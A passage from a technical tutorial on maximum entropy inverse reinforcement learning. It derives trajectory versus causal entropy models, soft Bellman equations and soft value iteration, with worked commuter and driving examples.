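Suppose two actions have the same reward. One leads to a single final state, and the other leads to one of eight final states with equal probability. Trajectory entropy is highest when all nine trajectories are equally likely, so maximum entropy gives the uncertain action a probability of 8/9. Causal entropy is highest when each action has a probability of 1/2. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the environment's contribution to trajectory entropy "bonus entropy" and warns that it draws policies towards highly random parts of the state space.

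The 2008 formula does not have this problem, although critics often attribute it to maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning in general. The formula weights each of the eight trajectories by its transition probability of 1/8, so together they weigh as much as the ninth, and each action has probability 1/2. The formula favors uncertainty only when some outcomes are better than others, as in the lottery.

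### An exact derivation

The transition probabilities entered the 2008 formula through a heuristic argument, but Snoswell and colleagues later derived the same formula exactly. Let q(τ) = P(s₀) ∏ₜ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) be the weight that the environment alone gives to a trajectory. If all trajectories have the same length and every state has the same number of actions, q is proportional to the trajectory distribution of an agent that acts uniformly at random. The problem is to

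minimise KL(p‖q), subject to Σ_τ p(τ) φ(τ) = μᴱ and Σ_τ p(τ) = 1.

Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives log p(τ) − log q(τ) + 1 − θ·φ(τ) + ν = 0, so p(τ) = q(τ) exp(θ·φ(τ)) / Z(θ). This is the trajectory model, derived without assuming anything about the effect of randomness or assuming a constant Z. When the dynamics are deterministic, q is the same for every possible trajectory, and the problem reduces to maximising entropy.

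*Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2009) had already proposed an objective of this kind, maximising entropy relative to an "uncontrolled distribution" proportional to q. However, the recursion printed in the paper does not solve that problem. It puts the average over next states inside the exponential, as the causal model does, but averages Z where the causal model averages log Z.

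The KL derivation gives the 2008 formula a precise meaning and leads to a sampling algorithm that does not require the transition probabilities. But the model is still too optimistic, because the minimisation ranges over every distribution on trajectories, including those that no policy could produce. Snoswell and colleagues suggest interpreting the result as a policy that varies over time, but this fails on the risky path, where the distribution includes successful shortcuts and practically no falls. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024) states more generally that, with random dynamics, the maximum entropy solution over paths might not factor into a policy and the true transition probabilities.

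Splitting the divergence shows exactly what remains of the problem. With a fixed starting state,

KL(p‖q) = −(causal entropy of p) + E[Σₜ KL(p's transitions ‖ true transitions)].

The trajectory model can therefore change the odds of any outcome, subject to the penalty in the last term. On the risky path, turning an even chance into near-certain success incurs a penalty of log 2, which is why the shortcut has half the weight of the safe route. The formula is correct for some control problems, where an agent can alter its transition probabilities subject to this penalty, but a driver on an icy road has no such control.

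Requiring p to use the true transitions makes the last term zero. Minimising the divergence then means maximising causal entropy, which gives the causal model. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) imposes this restriction for the same reason, since without it the next states "conspire" to produce good outcomes. The trajectory model and the causal model have the same objective and the same feature constraints, and differ only in whether p may depart from the true transition probabilities.

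### When the bias matters

If every action has a single certain outcome, the log of the average exponential is V(s′), and the two models coincide. The bias also disappears if all the possible outcomes of an action have the same value V(s′). If their values differ only slightly, the trajectory model overvalues the action by about half the variance of V(s′).

The size of the bias thus depends on how strongly the demonstrator responds to reward. Suppose a road has a 50% chance of a jam that adds 20 minutes, so the average delay is 10 minutes. The trajectory model treats this risk as equivalent to a guaranteed delay of 8.2 minutes for the inconsistent commuter, whose fitted weight is −0.036 per minute, but only 0.7 minutes for a driver with a weight of −1 per minute. As the demonstrator gets closer to optimal, the model gets closer to valuing each action by its best possible outcome.

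A biased model can still yield a useful reward, as the exact algorithm did on FrozenLake's slippery grid. But that test had a single goal and did not require weighing a small chance of a large loss against a modest gain.

Recent texts differ in how they handle random outcomes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that the log-of-average formula overweights unlikely favourable transitions, whereas the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) multiplies the exponential of the reward by the transition probabilities in its model for stochastic environments. Some widely used algorithms also rely on deterministic dynamics. Gleave and Toyer point out that guided cost learning, which estimates the partition function from sampled trajectories, starts from the trajectory model. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which learns a reward by distinguishing demonstrations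 from the imitator's behaviour, can start from the causal model, but many of its key theoretical results hold only in deterministic environments.

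## Causal entropy and its worst-case guarantee

The trajectory model lets an agent act as if it knew how chance would turn out. Preventing this requires each action's probability to depend only on the states seen so far. Information theorists had already defined such probabilities for communication channels with feedback, where the sender sees what has arrived and can adjust what to send next.

### Causal conditioning

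Write S for the whole sequence of states, A for the whole sequence of actions and T for the last time step. By the chain rule, the ordinary conditional probability of the actions given the states is

P(A | S) = ∏ₜ P(aₜ | s₀, …, s_T, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁).

Every action here depends on every state, including the states that come after it. The causally conditioned probability has a double bar and stops at the current state:

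P(A ‖ S) = ∏ₜ P(aₜ | s₀, …, sₜ, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁).

The probability of a trajectory is P(A ‖ S) multiplied by q(τ), where q(τ) is the product of the starting and transition probabilities. P(A ‖ S) describes the agent and q(τ) describes the environment, so we can hold q(τ) fixed and vary only P(A ‖ S).

Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, trace the idea to Hans Marko, who studied two-way communication in the 1960s and used his theory to analyse the social behaviour of two monkeys. In 1990 James Massey defined the directed information from a sequence X to a sequence Y as

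I(X → Y) = Σᵢ I(x₁, …, xᵢ; yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁),

where I on the right is mutual information, the amount by which learning one quantity lowers the entropy of another. Each term counts only what the X symbols so far reveal about the next Y symbol. Massey used this quantity to bound how much a channel with feedback can carry. Gerhard Kramer, one of the co-authors of *Directed Information*, introduced the notation for causal conditioning in a 1998 thesis on the same subject.

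### Causal entropy

The causal entropy is the entropy that goes with this kind of conditioning:

H(A ‖ S) = E[−log P(A ‖ S)] = Σₜ H(aₜ | s₀, …, sₜ, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁).

A two-step example shows how causal entropy differs from ordinary conditional entropy. A driver tosses a fair coin to choose between a main road and a shortcut, both of which lead to the town centre. The driver arrives there early on 90% of trips by the main road and 10% of trips by the shortcut, then tosses the coin again to choose between two car parks. The recorded state in the town centre is only "early" or "late".

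Each choice is a fair coin toss given what the driver has seen, so the causal entropy is 0.693 + 0.693 = 1.386. The conditional entropy H(A | S) is lower because it also conditions on the arrival time. Someone who knows that the driver arrived early can guess the main road with 90% accuracy, so the entropy of that choice falls to 0.325 and the total to 1.018. But the arrival time is not yet known at the junction, so it cannot help anyone there predict the choice.

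Extra information never raises entropy on average, so the causal entropy is always at least as large as the conditional entropy. By Massey's conservation law, the difference is the directed information from the actions to the later states, which is 0.368 here. Conditional entropy therefore counts an action as less unpredictable if later states reveal it. On a road map where every road leads to a different place, the states reveal every action, so the conditional entropy is zero for every policy and maximising it cannot help to choose between policies.

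If the task has a discount, Gleave and Toyer also discount the entropy, weighting the term for step t by γᵗ. This makes the entropy consistent with the discounted return and keeps the sum finite when the task never ends.

### The constrained problem

The 2010 paper by Ziebart and colleagues takes the transition probabilities as given and asks for the policy that solves

maximise H(A ‖ S), subject to E[Σₜ φ(sₜ, aₜ)] = μᴱ,

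where the action probabilities must also sum to one after every history. The expectation uses the real transition probabilities, so a policy cannot match a low number of falls by assuming good luck. When the features depend on one step at a time and the next state depends only on the current state and action, the solution needs no memory of earlier states. It has the form π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), where Q(s, a) is θ·φ(s, a) plus the average of V over the next states, and V(s) is the logarithm of Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)). With a fixed horizon, Q and V also depend on the time step.

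Whether the problem is convex depends on the variables used to express it. Ziebart and colleagues describe it as convex, which for a maximisation means that the objective is concave and every point between two allowed solutions is also allowed. Gleave and Toyer use different variables and correctly write that the same problem is "not convex in general".

Gleave and Toyer use the action probabilities at each step as the optimization variables. Suppose a driver continues past a first junction with probability p and then, at a second junction, crosses a bridge with probability q. The only feature is the number of bridge crossings, and the demonstrator averages one crossing in four trips, so the constraint is pq = ¼. The policies (p, q) = (1, ¼) and (¼, 1) both satisfy this constraint, but the policy halfway between them, (⅝, ⅝), violates it because it crosses the bridge on 39% of trips. In general,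 the chance of reaching a state depends on products of earlier action probabilities, so feature expectations are not linear in those probabilities.

Ziebart and colleagues use the products P(A ‖ S) themselves. In the example, these are the probabilities of turning off at the first junction, of continuing without crossing, and of crossing. The two policies become (0, ¾, ¼) and (¾, 0, ¼), and their midpoint, (⅜, ⅜, ¼), still has one crossing in four trips. This midpoint corresponds to p = ⅝ and q = ⅖ and is the solution with the highest causal entropy.

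Feature matching is a linear constraint in these variables, and further linear constraints prevent later states from influencing earlier actions. The objective is concave because it is a sum of terms −q(τ) x log x, one for each trajectory τ, where x is the causally conditioned probability and q(τ) is a fixed positive weight determined by the environment. However, the number of variables grows exponentially with the length of the task.

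### The occupancy-measure form

A third choice of variables keeps the problem both convex and small. The occupancy measure ρ(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. A set of non-negative numbers ρ(s, a) is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when it satisfies the Bellman flow constraints,

Σₐ ρ(s, a) = P(s₀ = s) + γ Σₛ′,ₐ′ P(s | s′, a′) ρ(s′, a′) for every state s.

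The left side counts the visits to s, and the right side counts the ways of getting there: by starting in s or by arriving from somewhere else. Dividing ρ(s, a) by ρ(s) = Σₐ ρ(s, a) gives back the policy, except in states that the agent never visits, where any action probabilities will do. The problem becomes

maximise −Σₛ,ₐ ρ(s, a) log(ρ(s, a)/ρ(s)), subject to Σₛ,ₐ ρ(s, a) φ(s, a) = μᴱ and the flow constraints.

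All the constraints are linear, and the objective is concave. Averaging the occupancy measures of two policies gives a policy that, in each state, averages their action distributions, weighted by how often each policy visits that state. The entropy of an average of distributions is at least the average of their entropies, so the causal entropy of the averaged policy is at least the average of the two causal entropies. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) proves that the objective is strictly concave, so there is only one solution. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove the same for any strictly convex penalty on the policy in place of negative entropy.

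The table below compares the three choices for a task with two states, two actions and 20 steps. For such a task the occupancy measure needs a separate entry for each step.

| Variables | Feature matching | Convex? | Number of variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action probabilities at each step | Not linear | No | 80 |
| Causally conditioned probabilities | Linear | Yes | About 1.1 trillion |
| Occupancy measure | Linear | Yes | 80 |

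The occupancy form is also convenient for tasks that never end, where a probability distribution over complete trajectories is awkward to work with. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* uses it for games with very many players, each of whom responds to the average behaviour of the rest. Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, do the same without discounting, replacing discounted visits with long-run frequencies. They must assume that these frequencies converge under every policy, an assumption that discounting makes unnecessary.

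### When strong duality holds

Solving the problem through reward weights requires strong duality. Attach the multipliers θ to the feature constraint to get the Lagrangian

ℒ(π, θ) = H(A ‖ S) + θ·(μ(π) − μᴱ).

The dual problem maximises ℒ over policies for each θ and then minimises the result over θ. Its optimal value is never below that of the original problem. Strong duality means the two values are equal. If the minimum over θ is also attained, the policy that maximises ℒ at the best θ solves the original problem.

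According to Ziebart and colleagues, it is enough that some policy matches the demonstrated feature expectations and that the matching distribution has full support, meaning that it gives every available action a positive probability. These conditions concern the convex form of the problem. Changing variables to the action probabilities alters neither the optimal value of the original problem nor the maximum of ℒ for any θ, so the conditions also justify Gleave and Toyer's derivation, which applies the standard method for convex problems to those probabilities.

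Real demonstrations can easily violate the matching condition when outcomes are random. On the risky path, half of all shortcuts end in the pit, but ten demonstrated shortcuts might include only three falls. If shortcuts and falls are both features, no policy can match these counts, so the dual has no minimum and the weights grow without limit. One remedy is to calculate the demonstrator's expected features from the observed choices and the known transition probabilities, which gives five falls for ten shortcuts. Another is to let each feature expectation differ from the demonstrated one by a small amount. Chen and Ziebart explain in *Discriminative System Identification via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* that this tolerance becomes a penalty on the size of the weights in the dual.

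A tolerance also restores full support when a driver always takes the same road, because the model can then give the other roads a small probability.

Strong duality can fail for a different reason when the discount factor must also be learned. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) considers demonstrations that reflect several unknown discount factors. Even at weights that match the demonstrations, raising a discount factor can increase the Lagrangian, because future entropy then counts more. The dual's value therefore exceeds that of the original problem.

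### A forecasting game

Jaynes argued for maximum entropy because a forecaster should not assume more than the data support. Ziebart and colleagues also give a guarantee about forecasting performance, stated in terms of a game between a forecaster and an opponent, usually called nature.

The forecaster first announces a probability for every action after every possible history. Nature then chooses how the demonstrator behaves. It may choose any behaviour at all, including one that depends on the whole history or that no reward would explain, provided that its feature expectation is μᴱ. The states follow the known transition probabilities. The forecaster's loss is the log loss added up over the actions, which Chen and Ziebart call the causal log loss:

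E[−Σₜ log π̂(aₜ | s₀, …, sₜ, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁)],

where π̂ is the forecast and the expectation is over nature's behaviour. The theorem is that the causal model's policy has the smallest possible worst-case loss, and that this loss equals its own causal entropy. (The formula printed in the 2010 paper leaves out the minus sign of the log loss.)

The proof takes a few lines. Let π be the causal model's policy, fitted so that its feature expectation is μᴱ. Its log loss on one action is

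−log π(aₜ | sₜ) = V(sₜ) − θ·φ(sₜ, aₜ) − Σₛ′ P(s′ | sₜ, aₜ) V(s′).

The final term is the average of V(sₜ₊₁), because the next state really does follow P. When we add up the expected losses over a trajectory, V at each later state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. These terms cancel. With V equal to zero after the last step, what remains is

expected log loss = E[V(s₀)] − θ·μᴱ.

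The causal model's expected loss depends on nature's behaviour only through μᴱ, which is fixed, so the loss is the same whatever nature does. If nature plays π itself, the loss is the causal entropy of π, so it equals that entropy in every case.

No other forecast π̂ can guarantee a lower loss. Nature can choose π, and the expected loss of π̂ is then the causal entropy of π plus a KL divergence, which is never negative. The worst-case loss of π̂ is therefore at least the causal entropy of π. The same calculation proves that π has the highest causal entropy, since the entropy of any other allowed behaviour is at most the loss of π against it. The proof also works with a discount if the log losses are discounted in the same way.

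The commuter's four routes illustrate the result. The roads are deterministic, so the causal model gives the routes the same probabilities as the trajectory model. The table compares this forecast with one that copies the observed frequencies and another that moves 1% of the probability to the high street, which the driver never took. The driver's two possible behaviours have the same average minutes and turns.

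| Forecast | Loss if the driver never takes the high street | Loss if the driver takes it on 80% of trips |
|---|---|---|
| Causal model | 1.379 | 1.379 |
| Observed frequencies | 1.055 | Infinite |
| Observed frequencies, with 1% for the high street | 1.065 | 4.006 |

The causal model does worse than the other forecasts if the driver keeps behaving as in the ten recorded trips, but it has an advantage if only the averages are reliable.

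The trajectory model has no such guarantee when outcomes are random. Its Q does not use the average of V, so the values no longer cancel, and its loss depends on which risks the demonstrator takes. For the demonstrator who takes the risky shortcut on 1% of trips, with falls as the only feature, the exact trajectory model has an expected log loss of 0.417 on the choice of route, compared with 0.056 for the causal model.

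### Where the theorem comes from

Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, give the corresponding proof for a single random outcome. If p(x) = exp(θ·φ(x))/Z, then −log p(x) has the same expectation under every distribution with the same average of φ. They call p an equaliser rule and trace the game-theoretic argument back to at least Topsøe in 1979. For Jaynes's die, the exponential distribution has an expected log loss of 1.61 under any distribution with an average of 4.5, including one where the die lands only on 4 or 5, with equal probability.

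In the 2010 version, the forecaster predicts a sequence of actions one at a time, as chance reveals the states, instead of predicting a single outcome. Ziebart's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), uses the same result to justify keeping a model as uncertain as its constraints allow. The argument extends beyond agents and rewards. *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2013) applies the principle to any unknown process that interacts with a known one. Chen and Ziebart take the policy as known and forecast how an unfamiliar system will respond to it, which reverses the usual roles.

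Grünwald and Dawid do not present the theorem as a general defence of maximum entropy. They note that minimax methods have their own problems and that maximum entropy can conflict with Bayesian updating. A forecaster with good reason to think that the commuter has strong habits should use that information, even though the averages do not contain it.

### What the guarantee needs

The cancellation in the proof requires the right transition probabilities. If the forecaster uses P̂ when the truth is P, the expected loss becomes

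E[V(s₀)] − θ·μᴱ + E[Σₜ Σₛ′ (P(s′ | sₜ, aₜ) − P̂(s′ | sₜ, aₜ)) V(s′)].

The extra term depends on the demonstrator's behaviour, so nature can increase the loss by choosing actions whose outcomes are more likely than the forecaster predicted. For example, a model that overstates the danger of an icy road will assign too little probability to the behaviour of a driver who knows the road is usually safe.

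The guarantee also assumes exact feature expectations. Alkır and colleagues, for instance, treat the demonstrator's long-run averages as given, but a real forecaster has to estimate them from a limited number of trips. Errors in these estimates have a limited effect. If the forecaster fits the model to μ̂ but the demonstrator's true expectation is μᴱ, the expected loss changes by θ·(μ̂ − μᴱ). If the commuter's true average were 19.8 minutes instead of 18.8, the loss would rise by only 0.036. The effect is larger when the weights θ are large, as they are for nearly optimal demonstrators.

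Grünwald and Dawid show that each loss function has its own version of entropy to maximise. Shannon entropy is the right one for log loss, which penalises a forecaster heavily for giving a low probability to something that happens. A taxi company that only wants to guess the most likely route has a different loss, so it would maximise a different entropy.

Even when all these conditions hold, the guaranteed loss may be high. If the features carry no information about the choice of action, the causal model gives all actions equal probability or favours those that leave more options open later. This forecast has the lowest worst-case loss given the constraints, but it is not very useful.

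The theorem is about predicting actions, not recovering the demonstrator's reward. Nature's behaviour need not maximise any reward, and θ enters the proof only as the multipliers that make the features match. For example, if every route to work crosses exactly one bridge, any weight on bridges gives the same predictions, so even perfect predictions would not show whether the driver likes bridges.

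### The 2010 prediction tests

Ziebart and colleagues tested the causal model's predictions in two simulated settings and also ran a helicopter control test. In the pursuit game described earlier, they compared the causal model with what they call a latent conditional random field, which is the trajectory model with action probabilities computed by summing over all possible future states and actions.

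The agents take turns moving, and the chase continues after they meet because there is no capture. In some simulations, one evader helped its pursuer corner a second, more desirable evader, and was spared as a result.

The forecaster has to learn a reward for all three agents, which takes the test outside the conditions of the theorem. Each agent's environment includes the other agents, so its transition probabilities depend on policies that the forecaster also has to estimate. The joint problem is also no longer convex, because the feature constraints multiply the policies of different agents. Ziebart and colleagues therefore fit one agent at a time while holding the others fixed, and accept that the result may not be the best overall.

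The paper plots the two models' average log loss per action against each other but gives no numerical summary of the causal model's advantage. (It calls the measure perplexity, although its formula is an average log probability.) The test therefore supports the claim that the causal model predicts better, but provides little information about how much better. The comparison is still relevant because both models use the same features and differ in how they treat future states.

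The other test involves partial observation. A mechanic has to repair a car that will not start but cannot see which parts have failed. At each step, the mechanic can replace a component or test it to learn its condition. The features of each action are its cost to the owner, the mechanic's profit and the time taken, so the weights can distinguish an honest mechanic from an overbooked or a greedy one. The model replaces the states in the causal entropy with the mechanic's observations and averages over the hidden condition of the parts. Causal conditioning matters here because a later test may reveal that the battery was dead all along, which the mechanic did not know when choosing the first action.

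Ziebart and colleagues generated the data by computing the optimal value of each action for a fixed set of weights, adding random noise, and having the mechanic choose the action with the highest noisy value until the car worked. They compared the causal model with a simpler Markov model that predicts each action in proportion to how often it occurred in the training data. The causal model had a lower error rate and a lower log loss, even with a tenth of the training data, and its error rate soon approached the minimum that the mechanic's random choices allow. This is evidence that modelling the mechanic's goals helps when data are scarce. It does not show that causal entropy was responsible, because the test included neither the trajectory model nor any other model that learns a reward.

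## Soft Bellman equations and soft value iteration

The causal model's policy has the form π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). Differentiating the Lagrangian gives this form and a way to compute Q and V. The resulting algorithm is ordinary value iteration with the maximum over actions replaced by a smoother function.

### Derivation

For fixed weights θ, the Lagrangian H(A ‖ S) + θ·(μ(π) − μᴱ) is the causal entropy plus the expected return under r = θ·φ, minus the constant θ·μᴱ. Drop the constant and give the entropy a weight α, the temperature, which is 1 in the constrained problem. With a discount on both terms and a separate policy πₜ for each time step, the problem is to maximise

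J(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ (r(sₜ, aₜ) − α log πₜ(aₜ | sₜ))].

Let Qₜ(s, a) be the reward for taking action a in state s at step t, plus everything that later steps contribute:

Qₜ(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[Σₖ γᵏ⁻ᵗ (r(sₖ, aₖ) − α log πₖ(aₖ | sₖ)) | sₜ = s, aₜ = a],

where k runs over the steps after t. Let ρₜ(s) = γᵗ P(sₜ = s) be the discounted probability of being in s at step t. The choice made there contributes

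ρₜ(s) Σₐ πₜ(a | s) (Qₜ(s, a) − α log πₜ(a | s))

to J. Since ρₜ depends only on earlier choices and Qₜ only on later ones, both stay fixed when we vary πₜ(a | s). Attach a multiplier νₜ(s) to the constraint that the action probabilities sum to one, and set the derivative to zero:

ρₜ(s) (Qₜ(s, a) − α log πₜ(a | s) − α) − νₜ(s) = 0.

Now write Vₜ(s) for α + νₜ(s)/ρₜ(s), which collects the terms that are the same for every action. Solving for the policy gives

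πₜ(a | s) = exp((Qₜ(s, a) − Vₜ(s))/α).

The probabilities must sum to one, so Vₜ(s) = α log Σₐ exp(Qₜ(s, a)/α). To get a recursion for Q, separate the next step from the rest of the sum in its definition. The next step and everything after it contribute γ times the average of Qₜ₊₁(s′, a′) − α log πₜ₊₁(a′ | s′). By the formula for the policy, this difference equals Vₜ₊₁(s′) whichever action a′ the agent takes. Therefore

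Qₜ(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) Vₜ₊₁(s′).

These are the soft Bellman equations. In states the agent cannot reach, ρₜ(s) is zero and the policy there has no effect on J, so we can use the same formula. Gleave and Toyer derive the equations this way. Ziebart and colleagues write Q and V as logarithms of normalising terms, and prove the result by substituting the recursion into the condition for a zero derivative.

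When the task never ends, the time subscripts disappear and the equations line up with the ordinary ones as follows.

| | Ordinary Bellman equations | Soft Bellman equations |
|---|---|---|
| Value of an action | Q⋆(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V⋆(s′)] | Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] |
| Value of a state | V⋆(s) = maxₐ Q⋆(s, a) | V(s) = α log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/α) |
| Probability of an action | Zero unless Q⋆(s, a) = V⋆(s) | exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/α) |

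A zero derivative does not guarantee a maximum, especially as the constrained problem is not convex in the action probabilities. To check that this is one, let p be any distribution over the actions in state s. Substituting Q = V + α log π gives

Σₐ p(a) (Q(s, a) − α log p(a)) = V(s) − α KL(p‖π).

The divergence is zero only when p = π, so π is the best choice at the last step. If π is used at all later steps, it is also the best choice at the current step, so by backward induction it is the best choice at every step.

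### Reward plus an entropy bonus

J is also the objective of an agent that receives the reward r and, at every step, a bonus of α times the entropy of its own action distribution. V(s) is then the maximum expected total of rewards and bonuses from state s onwards. In this reading, the agent has a reward and benefits from randomising, whereas in the constrained problem entropy measures a forecaster's uncertainty and θ is a list of multipliers. Both readings give the same equations, so we cannot use observed behaviour to distinguish them. Gleave and Toyer use the bonus to model a demonstrator's suboptimal actions as random mistakes, though people may not actually choose this way.

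Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the same equations describe an agent that adds an independent, mean-zero Gumbel random utility to each action's value and always takes the action with the highest total, as in Rust's econometric models of the 1980s.

Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, use this objective in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward is known, to make agents explore more widely. They stress that the agent plans for future as well as present entropy. An agent that only randomises over its current options does not seek out states where it will have many good options later.

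Planning for future entropy also explains why the shared road has probability 2/3 in the earlier example of three equal routes. With α = 1, the choice between two equally good roads at junction C adds a bonus of log 2 to V(C). The older action-based rule omits this bonus because it uses Q⋆.

### Temperature

Suppose a state has two actions with values 1 and 0. The probability of the better one is 1/(1 + exp(−1/α)).

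| Temperature α | Probability of the better action | V |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.525 | 7.44 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 1.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 1.000005 |

As α falls towards zero, V(s) approaches the largest Q(s, a) and the policy approaches an optimal one. As α rises, the policy approaches a uniform choice, and most of V comes from the entropy bonus. V(s) is always at least the largest Q(s, a) and exceeds it by at most α log |A|, where |A| is the number of actions. It reaches this upper limit when all actions have the same Q-value.

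The size of the entropy bonus also limits how much return the soft-optimal policy gives up. This policy has the highest sum of return and bonus, and a return-maximizing policy has a bonus of at least zero, so the soft-optimal policy's return falls short of the maximum by at most its own bonus. With a discount factor γ < 1, the bonus is at most α log |A|/(1 − γ). For two actions and γ = 0.9, this limit is 6.9 at α = 1 and 0.69 at α = 0.1.

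Only the ratio of reward to temperature affects the policy. Doubling both r and α doubles Q and V and leaves every probability unchanged. Inverse reinforcement learning can therefore set α = 1 without loss of generality, because the fitted weights can grow or shrink to compensate.

### The algorithm

For a task with a last step T, soft value iteration works backwards:

1. Set V to zero after step T.
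2. For each step t from T down to 0, compute Qₜ(s, a) for every state and action from the values at step t + 1.
3. Compute Vₜ(s) = α log Σₐ exp(Qₜ(s, a)/α) for every state, then the policy exp((Qₜ − Vₜ)/α).

This gives the exact answer after one sweep per time step. The policy generally depends on t, because an agent with two steps left may act differently from one with twenty.

If the task never ends, there is no last step to start from, so the algorithm starts with any guess for V, such as zero everywhere, and repeats the same sweep until the values stop changing. The result is one policy for all time steps.

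A sweep of soft value iteration needs about |S|²|A| multiplications, where |S| is the number of states and |A| is the number of actions, because it averages over all possible next states for each state–action pair. It also needs |S||A| exponentials. Ordinary value iteration needs the same multiplications but takes a maximum instead of exponentials and a logarithm. On a road map, each action leads to a single place, so a sweep processes each transition only once and needs far less computation.

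### Why the values converge

With γ below 1, repeated sweeps always converge to the same answer. The proof, which Haarnoja and colleagues adapt from earlier work by Fox and colleagues, treats a sweep as an operator 𝒯 on tables of action values:

(𝒯Q)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) α log Σₐ′ exp(Q(s′, a′)/α).

Take two tables, Q₁ and Q₂, and let ε be the largest difference between their entries. Then Q₁(s′, a′) ≤ Q₂(s′, a′) + ε everywhere. Adding ε to every action value in a state multiplies the sum of exponentials by exp(ε/α), so it adds exactly ε to the state's value:

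α log Σₐ′ exp(Q₁(s′, a′)/α) ≤ ε + α log Σₐ′ exp(Q₂(s′, a′)/α).

The same holds with Q₁ and Q₂ exchanged, so the two values of any state differ by at most ε. When 𝒯Q₂ is subtracted from 𝒯Q₁, the rewards cancel. Averaging over next states cannot increase the difference in values, and discounting multiplies it by γ. The tables 𝒯Q₁ and 𝒯Q₂ therefore differ by at most γε. Because 𝒯 shrinks distances in this way, it is a contraction.

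If Q₁ and Q₂ both solved the soft Bellman equations, 𝒯 would leave them unchanged, so ε ≤ γε and hence ε = 0, which means there is at most one solution. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, a solution exists and the sweeps converge to it. After k sweeps, the error is at most γᵏ times the initial error. This bound shrinks tenfold every 22 sweeps when γ = 0.9, and every 230 sweeps when γ = 0.99.

The error can be large even when values change little between sweeps. If the last sweep changed every value by at most δ, the remaining error is at most γδ/(1 − γ), which is 99δ for γ = 0.99. The values must be more accurate at low temperatures because an error of ε in Q can change the logarithm of an action probability by up to 2ε/α. At α = 0.1, an error of 0.01 could change a probability by up to 22%.

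Haarnoja and colleagues prove that another method, soft policy iteration, converges. It starts with any policy, computes the expected reward and bonus after each action under that policy, and uses these values as Q in the formula for a new policy. It then repeats these two steps with the new policy. The KL identity above implies that each new policy is at least as good as the previous one in every state.

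### A worked example

A driver at a junction J can take the main road to work, with a reward of −3, or a shortcut, with a reward of −1. The shortcut leads to work half the time. Otherwise the driver meets a blockage B, where the choices are to wait for it to clear, with a reward of −4, and then reach work, or to turn back to J, with a reward of −1. Work ends the trip and has a value of zero. Let γ = 0.9 and α = 1. The equations are

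- Q(J, main road) = −3, and Q(J, shortcut) = −1 + 0.9 × (½ × 0 + ½ × V(B));
- Q(B, wait) = −4, and Q(B, turn back) = −1 + 0.9 × V(J).

If V starts at zero, the first sweep gives V(J) = log(exp(−3) + exp(−1)) = −0.873 and V(B) = log(exp(−4) + exp(−1)) = −0.951. In the next sweep, the shortcut is worth −1 + 0.45 × (−0.951) = −1.428, so V(J) = log(exp(−3) + exp(−1.428)) = −1.239.

| Sweeps | V(J) | V(B) |
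|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.873 | −0.951 |
| 2 | −1.239 | −1.682 |
| 3 | −1.503 | −1.974 |
| 4 | −1.604 | −2.177 |
| Limit | −1.726 | −2.342 |

After ten sweeps, both values are within 0.003 of the limit. The general bound guarantees only an error below 0.82. Convergence is faster here because many trips end after one or two choices, and errors do not spread beyond the end of a trip.

At the limit, the shortcut is worth −2.054, so its probability is exp(−2.054 + 1.726) = 0.72. A driver who meets the blockage turns back with probability 0.81. The ordinary Bellman equations give V⋆(J) = −2.437 and V⋆(B) = −3.193, and an optimal driver always takes the shortcut and turns back on meeting the blockage.

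The soft value of J is higher than the optimal return because it includes the entropy bonus. The soft-optimal driver's expected return is −2.708, which is 0.27 worse than optimal, and the expected bonus is 0.983. Their sum is V(J) = −1.726, up to rounding. At α = 0.1, the bonus is much smaller, and the probability of the shortcut rises to 0.996.

### What can fail without a discount

The contraction proof fails at γ = 1 because a sweep may not shrink the distance between two value tables. Soft value iteration still converges if the task ends after a fixed number of steps, but it may not converge if trajectories can contain loops.

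Suppose that at every step an agent can stop or continue, and both actions have zero reward. With γ = 0.9 and α = 1, the soft Bellman equation V = log(1 + exp(0.9V)) has the solution V = 1.80, and the agent continues with probability 0.835. Continuing is more likely because the agent receives no entropy bonuses after it stops. At γ = 1 the equation becomes V = log(1 + exp(V)), which has no finite solution, so soft value iteration increases V without bound.

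Soft values can be infinite even when every reward is negative. In an earlier example, a driver had two ways to continue after each stretch of road, with a reward of −0.5 per stretch, and the total weight of all paths was infinite. At α = 1, a choice between two roads can add an entropy bonus of up to log 2 ≈ 0.69. This exceeds the 0.5 penalty for the stretch, so the driver can keep increasing the total by never arriving. At α = 0.5 the bonus is at most 0.35, which is less than the penalty, and the values are finite.

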